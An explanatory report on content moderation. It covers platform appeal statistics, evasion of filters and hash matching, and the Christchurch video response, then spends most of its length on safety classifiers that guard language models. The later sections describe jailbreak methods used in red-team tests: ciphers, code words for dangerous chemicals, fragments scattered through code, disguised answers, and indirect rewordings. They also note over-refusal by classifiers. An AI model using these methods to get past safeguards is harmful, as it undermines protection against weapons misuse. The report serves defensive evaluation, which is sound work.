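Public records reveal little about how many users such an episode affected. On 10 May 2024, for instance, TikTok filed an unusually large number of account suspensions in the EU database. Shahi and colleagues could not tell why it had suspended so many accounts, because the recorded reasons were too general. The suspensions could have been a successful operation against spammers or a serious error.

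### What successful appeals reveal

Users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in the two years after the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The error rate across all moderation decisions is probably lower than 30%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But the total number of mistakes is probably higher than 50 million, since many people who lose a post never appeal.

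Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, also hears complaints about posts that a platform has refused to remove. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of its hate speech cases between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the news report *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. These samples are small and unusual, because only people who feel strongly about a decision are likely to pursue it this far, but they suggest that a platform's own review leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

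Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose a way to use appeals without assuming that the people who appeal are typical. Each successful appeal identifies at least one wrongful removal, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals, however many other users did not appeal.

Suppose a company promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so we can tell that the company broke its promise without checking a sample.

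Some reversals may not be admissions of error. A moderator might restore a post out of goodwill, or because the user supplied new evidence. Let D be the number of removals, R the number of reversals, b the promised maximum error rate and ε the share of reversals that do not reflect a real mistake. The company has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

With the numbers above, this holds unless ε is more than 36%. To dispute this, the company would have to argue that over a third of its own reversals were unjustified or unrelated to a mistake.

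The same reasoning works for missed violations. If a user reports a post and the company agrees that it should have removed the post earlier, that is one confirmed miss. Suppose there are 140,000 confirmed misses alongside the 1,000,000 removals. Even if every removal was correct, recall cannot be higher than

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) ≈ 88%

The calculation works only if the million removals include every violating post the company took down by any route. Leaving some out would make recall look lower than it is.

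Real figures may reveal little about how much violating content platforms miss, however. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 notices of illegal content from EU users and removed content for breaking its policies in response to about 121,000 of them. It removed 23.8 million items of ordinary users' content on its own initiative. If each of those 121,000 notices counted as a confirmed miss, recall would be at most about 99.5%, but Facebook reported a recall of 52% for the following six months. The notices cover only one of the ways people report posts, and most people who see a violating post never report it.

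Some of that silence may be due to the reporting tool. Meta describes the tool as easily accessible, but the European Commission has accused Facebook and Instagram of lacking an easy way to report illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). A confusing form would reduce the number of confirmed misses without reducing the number of violating posts.

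### What outsiders still cannot check

These calculations can show that a company missed its target, but not that it met it. Few successful appeals could mean that the company makes few mistakes, that users have given up appealing, or that the company rejects appeals it should grant. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such results as "no contradiction detected" rather than as proof of good moderation. If the rules let users appeal so few removals that the measured error rate could not exceed the target even if every appeal succeeded, the result should count as uninformative.

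Comparing successful appeals with the company's own audit can reveal errors in the audit or the records, but it is a poor test of moderation quality. If an audit concludes that there were at most 40,000 wrongful removals, but users have already won 47,000 appeals, the audit or the records must be wrong. But if moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the audit's upper limit rises too, and the two figures remain consistent.

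Outsiders also lack much of the data these checks need. EU law requires companies to report their results but not to set a target in advance, so there is usually no target to compare the results with. The successful appeals counted must also come from the same group of removals as the total. Meta's count of restored posts does not meet that condition because, as Meta explains, it includes posts the company restored after finding a problem itself and some it restored because circumstances had changed.

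If a company defines accuracy as the share of its decisions that survive appeal, comparing its accuracy with its appeals is pointless because both come from the same records. The company could also improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Tessa and colleagues note that agreement between a company's summary report and its database records shows only that its reporting is consistent.

Companies also judge correctness by their own rules. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. If a company relaxes a rule, as Meta did on hate speech, decisions that would have counted as missed violations can count as correct. A company's classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors can also misread a rule in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using more varied evaluators and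 fresh test cases to catch these shared errors, but acknowledge that this would not catch them all.

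## How do people evade platform moderation, and what do platforms do about it?

Some violations get past moderation because a classifier or reviewer misjudges an undisguised post. Others get past because the poster disguised them, and many of these posters try again when a disguise fails.

### Disguised words

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces words that break its chat rules with hash marks. The sender sees the hash marks too and learns at once which wording was blocked. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million messages in four Roblox games and found that the filter had masked part of about 4% of them. They then read the chat histories of 94 users whose messages had been masked repeatedly. These users respelled the blocked word, replaced it with a code word, or, most often, split the message over several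 lines. Some tried one variant after another to find out what the filter would allow. Because the study selected users who had been masked repeatedly, it describes how persistent users behave but doesn't measure how common evasion is.

For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 1,755 videos that featured or targeted teenagers and could harm them. The videos came from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and its rival Kwai. About 11% used euphemisms or misleadingly positive wording, and 23% added distractions such as irrelevant slogans, emojis or visual effects. The shares among all harmful uploads are probably lower, because undisguised videos tended to disappear sooner, leaving fewer for the researchers to find.

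*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) points out that coded spelling involves a trade-off between staying readable and avoiding detection. To reach a large audience, a code has to be one that strangers can work out, which means moderators can too. But banning it may only lead users to invent another. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in videos that promote eating disorders: platforms ban particular terms, users invent new spellings, and some of the meaning moves into pictures and sounds that only members of the group recognise.

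Blocking every known code would also hurt innocent users. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) says vulnerable users sometimes write in code to protect themselves, so it recommends using code detection to support a judgement about context rather than replace it.

### Pictures, sound and edited copies

A filter that checks only captions will miss words spoken aloud or written inside the picture. Zhou and colleagues tested several classifiers on the same kinds of video. One that used only text was right 79% of the time, while the best one, which used video frames, on-screen text and a speech transcript, was right 94% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the best classifier's larger and newer underlying model.

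On TikTok, users can attach an existing audio clip to a new video, and far-right users have spread hateful material this way. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked such videos and found that very few disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. The paper attributes this to TikTok's heavy reliance on users to report hate. Although TikTok's own figures show that automated systems make nearly all removals, it leaves some subjects, including hate speech, largely to its human moderators.

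Someone who wants to repost a banned picture or video can edit it so that matching software no longer recognizes it. The software treats two files as copies if their hashes are close enough, but *Double Down on Defense* (2026) explains that an attacker can push an image's hash past that threshold with changes that people cannot see. The platform can loosen the threshold, but then more unrelated images will match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore recommends that people check possible matches. Human review adds to the cost of a method that platforms value for being cheap.

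### New accounts and other services

Banned users who open new accounts often leave clues to their identity. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) examined 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and the one the same person used to replace it. The replacements often had similar usernames, edited the same pages and wrote in a similar style. A simple statistical model that used such clues scored 0.85 for spotting replacements early, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model ranked the banned accounts that might have had the same owner as a given replacement, the right one nearly always came first.

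Those results probably overstate how well the method works. The data include only pairs that somebody had already identified, so they miss people who changed their habits enough to escape notice. Wikipedia also keeps a public record of every edit, which gives investigators more to compare than a new account with two posts would.

Other users take the conversation to a service with less moderation. Kaushik and Hasan found Roblox players asking one another for usernames on other apps, sometimes in what looked like an adult grooming a child. When Roblox masked the name of one app, the player spelled it out in pieces. Roblox can no longer read the conversation once it has moved, and by then it may be too late for suspending the account to help.

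### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), Facebook's first account of its response. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

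Facebook's classifiers had not flagged the broadcast. In a second company statement, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen explains that the classifiers needed thousands of examples to learn from, and footage of this kind was rare. The footage also resembled video games, and if the classifiers had flagged thousands of harmless game streams, reviewers might have missed the real attack. Facebook gave priority to user reports about live videos, but reports about videos that had just ended got priority only if the user gave suicide as the reason. The first person to report the attack chose a different reason, so that report did not get priority.

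Copies then spread quickly. Facebook removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, or 17 per second on average. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. At least one copy in five therefore got past the upload check, and more if Facebook missed some. Attempted uploads to YouTube peaked at one per second, according to Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*.

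Facebook had hashed the original video, but many of the copies looked different. A core group kept uploading edited versions to defeat the matching software. Many other people made matching harder without meaning to by filming a television or recording their computer screen, as did websites that re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Rosen says fewer versions circulate of official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, because news channels do not rebroadcast it and few ordinary users share it.

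Facebook added each version it found to its database. It also began matching soundtracks, since a video filmed from a television may look quite different but sound much the same. And it banned all copies of the footage, including clips that people shared to condemn the attack or report the news. The ban let Facebook remove any match without considering the context, but it also removed posts that the company might otherwise have allowed.

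By Facebook's own later count, it took down 4.5 million items connected with the shootings. About a year afterwards, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found videos of the attack on the site.

### A shared list of fingerprints

Facebook also shared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the 800 versions with other companies, through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017. When one member adds a hash, the others can look for matching files on their own services without receiving the footage or any information about who posted it. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

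Until 2019, the database covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which would not normally include a lone attacker. GIFCT widened the rules that year to include footage filmed by attackers, and after 2021 it added their written manifestos. It also set up a procedure for alerting members when an attack is likely to produce such material.

By the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Of these hashes, 90,772 were labeled Christchurch. The database averages about six hashes per item, so the Christchurch hashes might represent some 15,000 different images and videos, although the ratio could be quite different for such a heavily edited video. The previous year's report, GIFCT (2025), describes continuing attempts to share new versions of attackers' footage.

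A shared list also spreads its contributors' mistakes. GIFCT members can comment on whether a hash belongs in the database, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2025. Nearly all of it was favourable, though members may have commented mainly on the easy cases. Old entries may also be impossible to check, because companies delete the original files after a time to comply with privacy law, and nobody can tell from a hash what the picture was.

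The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose list of child sexual abuse images TikTok uses, checks every image and video before adding it. Its own assessors view each one and grade its severity, and a separate team reviews their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. IWF still added 317,101 new images and videos in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. GIFCT relies on its members to make the initial judgement, and they may define terrorist content slightly differently.

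Neither list protects a service that doesn't use it. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. TikTok joined that year, but GIFCT's report does not include it among the members using or connecting to the database.

### From a miss to a repair

Facebook's response to the Christchurch video included all the main steps by which a platform repairs a miss.

| Step | What Facebook did | Timing or scale |
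|---|---|---|
| Notice the miss | Heard from the police and from users | First user report 29 minutes after the broadcast began |
| Label it | Classed the shootings as terrorism and banned all copies | Immediately after the attack |
| Update the system | Hashed each version found and added sound matching | Sound matching in use the same day |
| Recheck what is already up | Removed copies that had passed the upload check | About 300,000 in 24 hours |
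| Act on accounts | Removed the suspect's accounts and looked for impostors | Within the first few days |

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, also promised to tighten the rules for live broadcasts, according to the German broadcaster DW. Rosen rejected delaying all live video by a few seconds because, with millions of broadcasts a day, the delay would do little good and would slow down users' reports.

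Speed matters most while a new version is spreading. Suppose people upload one version 600 times an hour. About 100 copies get through if the platform adds that version's hash after ten minutes, compared with 3,600 if it takes six hours. Updating a classifier usually takes longer than adding a hash because it requires many newly labelled examples.

Sharing hashes between companies adds a further delay because GIFCT's board must formally approve it for each attack. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* dates an attack in San Diego to 18 May 2026, and GIFCT (2026) activated sharing at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time the next day, at least eight hours later. After an attack in Montreal on 22 June, the gap was at least five and a half hours, based on the activation time in GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). After an attack in Schongau, Germany, on 8 July, the gap was less than a day, since GIFCT's *Incident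 Response* (2026) gives an activation time of 3:22 p.m. Eastern the same day. Members can block the footage on their own services while they wait. GIFCT's list and news page together show at least nine activations of this kind between March and October 2026, compared with two in all of 2025, although GIFCT broadened its procedure in September 2025, which may explain part of the rise.

All of these repairs depend on the platform receiving failed attempts as well as successful ones. Each of the 1.2 million uploads that Facebook blocked passed through its servers, where staff could study how people were altering the video. A failed attempt on Roblox likewise leaves a record of the new spelling and the account that used it. The platform can then close the gap for every user at once, including the person who found it. Someone who tests disguises against a filter on their own computer gives the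 developer no such record, and can keep using the old version after the developer has fixed it.

### When platforms had the means and still failed

Roblox can read every message and suspend any account, yet the users in Kaushik and Hasan's study kept getting harmful messages through. A small number of users sent most of the messages that the filter masked. The researchers conclude that Roblox mostly judges each message separately and makes little use of a user's record, though they could not observe suspensions directly, so Roblox may have acted against some of these users later. They suggest using a slower, more capable model to check the conversations of players whom the filter has caught repeatedly, which would cost far less than using it for everyone.

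Douyin and Kwai also control their own servers and accounts. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the harmful videos they had found in earlier months were still available.

| Platform | Found in | Minimum time since | Still available |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kwai | December 2025 | 1 month | 95.9% |
| Kwai | October 2025 | 3 months | 96.4% |
| Kwai | June 2025 | 6 months | 38.3% |
| Douyin | December 2025 | 1 month | 83.3% |
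| Douyin | October 2025 | 3 months | 77.8% |

These figures probably make the platforms look worse than they were. The researchers used a classifier to find harmful videos, and in testing it wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless ones. Harmful videos were only a small part of the feeds, so many of the flagged videos may have been harmless, and a platform has no reason to remove those. These errors make it harder to explain why most of the June videos were gone while nearly all the October ones remained. A likely reason is that the June videos were online in September 2025, when the Chinese government began a crackdown on content harmful to teenagers.

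The crackdown also changed what the platforms recommended. In July, the classifier flagged 14.6% and 12.9% of the videos recommended to Zhou and colleagues' two simulated teenage accounts. In October, it flagged 2.9% and 3.1%. False alarms would have made up a larger share of the October figures, so the real fall may have been steeper. With only two accounts, the exact size of the fall is uncertain, and some creators may have stopped posting such videos. But the crackdown gave Douyin and Kwai no new access to videos or accounts, so if their own actions caused much of the fall, they could have taken many of those actions before September.

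## How well do classifiers protect a language model when its operator runs them?

An AI company that hosts its own model has most of the powers of a social media platform, and it can also cut off a reply mid-sentence. Classifiers can work very well for such a company. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated attacks on its model Claude succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. But Claude had already undergone refusal training, and these classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

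### Where a classifier can look

Checking a prompt is simple because the whole text is available from the start. Replies are harder to check because chatbots display them while the model is still generating them. If the classifier waits for the full reply, the user has already read it, unless the operator holds it back until the check is done, which makes every user wait.

A *streaming* classifier rescores the reply after each token (a word or piece of a word), and the operator's software ends the reply as soon as the score passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes one trained to predict from an unfinished reply whether the complete reply would be harmful. The paper's system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks, but in 117 of the blocked cases the user would have received harmful information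 before the cutoff.

Streaming classifiers can also learn to judge the prompt instead of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small downloadable guard model from the company Astroware. In its first round of training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by judging only the prompt. The developers then tested it on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and it typically flagged the harmful replies 40 tokens too early.

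Training the guard further on such pairs and blending the result with the original model cut its false alarms by 38% on six public test sets. It still flagged 14.3% of the harmless replies and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. These figures may understate its error rates, because Lenin and colleagues used the guard's mistakes on the same six test sets to plan the extra training.

Operators can also choose how a classifier gets its policy. HaloGuard learns its policy during training and stores it in its weights, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever policy the operator supplies. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that combines the two approaches. It supports a fixed set of checks, including 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of attack, and the operator sends the definitions of the chosen checks along with each text. The model gives all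 its verdicts in one pass instead of writing them out word by word, which makes it up to 16 times faster than larger guard models.

A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the protected model's *activations*, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

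Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005. Their new design uses the highest score instead, so the passage still stands out.

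The best results came from a probe that classified the clear cases itself and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The platforms' two thresholds work similarly, but they send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The probe and language model together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. The combination did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

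A probe, unlike a separate classifier, works with only one model, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's method starts with a *constitution*, here a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A compliant language model writes prompts and replies for every category on the list. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some as *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results.

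Training the classifiers without the harmless examples generated from the list of allowed topics made them much worse at catching attacks for the same number of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the message said. This classifier would probably have blocked the scrambled question about untraceable payments that o1 refused, but it would also block a harmless puzzle written in the same cipher.

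Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model with no safeguards.

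The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. One appeared to succeed, but it relied on a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. It produced the fall from 86% to 4.4%, and raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Most of the extra refusals affected people with technical questions. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam set, but 26% of those in a graduate-level set.

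Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week attacking a system guarded by classifiers. According to the announcement, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Some of the most successful methods used ciphers or replaced the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word such as "water".

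### Did the classifiers need Claude's refusal training?

Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prototype's red-team prompts against several versions of Claude.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None (compliant model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer useful.

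The table lacks the combination that would show whether classifiers can replace refusal training, namely a compliant model with both classifiers. But the other rows put a limit on how badly it could have done. Refusal training stopped about 2 percentage points of the attacks. Suppose the classifiers would have missed every one of those. The share of successful attacks would then have been

0.5% + (16% − 14%) = 2.5%

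That is still far below the 14% that got past refusal training alone. The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 computer-generated attacks, which Anthropic selected because they worked on a compliant model. Claude's own training stopped 14% of them. If the classifiers had missed all of that 14%, 4.4% + 14% = 18.4% of the attacks would have succeeded, compared with the 86% that succeeded against refusal training alone.

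So for skilled attacks on these few subjects, the classifiers could probably have replaced the refusal training. The calculation is almost useless for plainly worded requests, because if a model refuses 99% of them, then in the same worst case nearly all of them would get through. A direct test would have to include these requests, which refusal training usually handles.

A fair replacement must also wrongly block no more requests than refusal training does. A prototype that refused 44% of traffic would surely fail that condition. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and did even better on the replayed prompts, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

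Another problem is that each classifier covers only some harms. A chemical weapons classifier isn't designed to stop someone who wants help planning a bank robbery, which Claude's refusal training also has to handle. An operator that gave up refusal training would need classifiers for every kind of harm it cared about, and each could add its own false alarms. Twenty classifiers that each flagged a different 0.38% of traffic would block 7.6% in total.

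### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's researchers later found two kinds of attack that often beat the first design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long block of code and tells the model to put them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so an output classifier that reads only the reply may mistake it for a recipe.

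These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but 32% and 49% with two of them. Attackers may find others that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. They then reduced the computation required in two stages, first by putting a smaller classifier in front of it and later by replacing the smaller classifier with a probe. Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to at least six of them.

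| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

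The fall in cost is dramatic. Anthropic says the last system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in security is less certain. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. They would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that discoveries are independent random events. Cunningham and colleagues had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools, although no bounty hunter did.

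Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new architecture. The 0.05% counts everything the system flagged in a month of real traffic, including any harmful requests, so the share of traffic it wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%.

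All four systems guarded ordinary Claude models with refusal training, so these results also come from adding classifiers to refusal training. The probe looks for signs in Claude's activations that a request is harmful, and refusal training may have strengthened those signs. A probe might therefore work less well on a compliant model, and the operator would have to test it separately.

### A guard that reads the operator's rules

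OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for operators with their own rules. A classifier for chemical weapons wouldn't help a video game forum find posts about cheating, but the forum could send gpt-oss-safeguard a policy on cheating along with each post.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests how well the guard model applies such policies. The model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger version, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, was correct on 46.3% of the items and the 20b version on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal equivalent, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, and the much larger general-purpose model GPT-5 thinking scored 43.2%.

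A score of 46.3% does not mean that the guard gets most individual decisions wrong. If it applies each of K policies correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting them all right is

q^K

OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. A score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five, or about 93% if there were ten.

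On two public test sets, the 120b version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high. The 20b version did just as well, so many operators may gain little from the larger one.

OpenAI recommends a reading model when a danger is new or changing, when there are too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. It says training a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks, but it also recommends the reading model for highly nuanced subjects, which sound similar. In practice, the choice probably depends on how many labelled examples the operator can get.

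Lenin and colleagues' figures fit that advice fairly well. Their trained guard has about 0.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's size, yet it had the higher average F1 score on their six test sets, 83.6% against 80.9%, though each model scored higher on three of them. The trained guard did far better on one set of question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled for safety, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did better on replies to questions that only sound dangerous.

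A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the content it is checking. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, using messages that tried to trick them into saying "access granted" against their orders. The 120b version resisted 73% of these messages and the 20b version 51%. The models may be more or less vulnerable when used as classifiers.

### Watching accounts as well as messages

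Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout its week-long public demo. Participants could learn from each failure and try again, and an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic says in real use it could look for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Platforms do much the same when they suspend accounts and add new detection rules.

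Attackers should be easy to notice because they are blocked far more often than ordinary users. When Cunningham and colleagues counted red-team attempts, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. Their latest system blocks about 0.05% of ordinary queries. In 200 queries, such an attacker would be blocked more than ten times, while the average user would have about a one in ten chance of being blocked at all.

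However, the 2025 classifiers flagged about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions, so a chemist could look much like an attacker. This is a good reason for a person to read the conversations before the company bans anyone. A careful attacker could also hide among ordinary users by sending many harmless queries or spreading the attack over several accounts, just as banned users return to platforms under new names.

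For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant conversations, which Safety Reasoner then examines against a detailed list of risks. OpenAI sometimes sends the reply without waiting for this second check. This makes the service faster, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds a problem, but a user who needed only one dangerous answer may already have it.

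### Separate rules, and a reason to keep refusals too

With a separate classifier, an operator can change the rules without changing the main model. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Its Safety Reasoner can apply a new policy faster than even a classifier could be retrained. But in some recent launches, the checking used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

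Operators can also add protection for their own field. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request may be about deceiving investors. A general guard model could easily miss this. Choi and colleagues trained a guard model on financial, medical and legal language, and it beat WildGuard, a widely used general guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. A bank could use such a guard with almost any language model without retraining the language model.

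Separate classifiers also make it easier to keep records. GLiGuard labels the type of harm it finds, so an operator can log each decision and send different problems to different teams. HaloGuard's input and output guards use the same list of policies, which helps an operator investigate cases where the two guards disagree. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard gives more detail, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, even rules not in the operator's policy. An auditor should therefore check the reasoning against the policy before relying on it.

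Operators can use classifiers alongside refusal training, as OpenAI does. In an approach it calls "defense in depth," OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, then adds further layers to catch unsafe prompts and replies. If refusal training and a classifier each missed 10% of harmful requests, and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. If they missed the same requests, 10% would still get through.

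Using both a classifier and refusal training also protects against faults in the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such faults can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, and the 128-token bug nearly was. If the filter fails, a refusal-trained model will still refuse many harmful requests, whereas a compliant model would answer them until somebody noticed the fault.

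## Do classifiers catch the requests that refusal training misses?

Classifiers miss many of the harmful requests that refusal-trained models answer, because both tend to fail to detect harm when the wording is mild or indirect. Adding a classifier to a refusal-trained model therefore gives less extra protection than you would expect from its test scores. A classifier could still be a fair replacement for refusal training, which does badly on the same requests.

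### One request, three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The example in Karne's instructions to the model was a plan to steal money from an elderly woman. In the indirect version, the user asks how a character in a story might quietly profit from an elderly neighbour. In the direct version, the user asks how to take the woman's money without her noticing, and in the blunt version, the user demands a foolproof way to rob her and escape punishment.

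Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Two people then reviewed 100 sets and agreed in at least 97 of them. They usually identified the indirect version but often confused the direct and blunt ones, so the experiment's most reliable comparison is between indirect wording and the other two.

Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests (2%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 340 of the indirect ones (53%).

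Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Karne had two automatic graders compare these answers with the original requests, because an indirect question might call for a milder answer. For 297 of the requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people reviewed 200 of the answers and called nearly all of them harmful.

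Ordinary test sets contain very few indirect requests. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, and Gemma answered 9% of the originals. A developer who tested only the originals would conclude that the refusal training worked well.

### What the guards missed

Karne then ran four guard models on the same requests. Each guard received only the prompt and used the threshold at which it flags 1% of harmless WildChat prompts.

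| Guard | Caught, of 307 indirect requests Gemma refused | Caught, of 340 indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 that softer wording got answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (OpenAI) | 63% | 55% | 153 |

Every guard did better on the requests that Gemma would have refused anyway than on the ones Gemma missed. The gap is widest for Llama Guard 3. It scores fairly well on an ordinary test because it flags 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma refuses 98% of those without a classifier.

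*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) gives another example of how a prompt classifier's recall can be a poor measure of how many harmful replies it prevents. In one of its datasets, only 37 of 618 harmful prompts drew a harmful reply. A classifier could catch 94% of the harmful prompts there and still miss all 37 that drew one.

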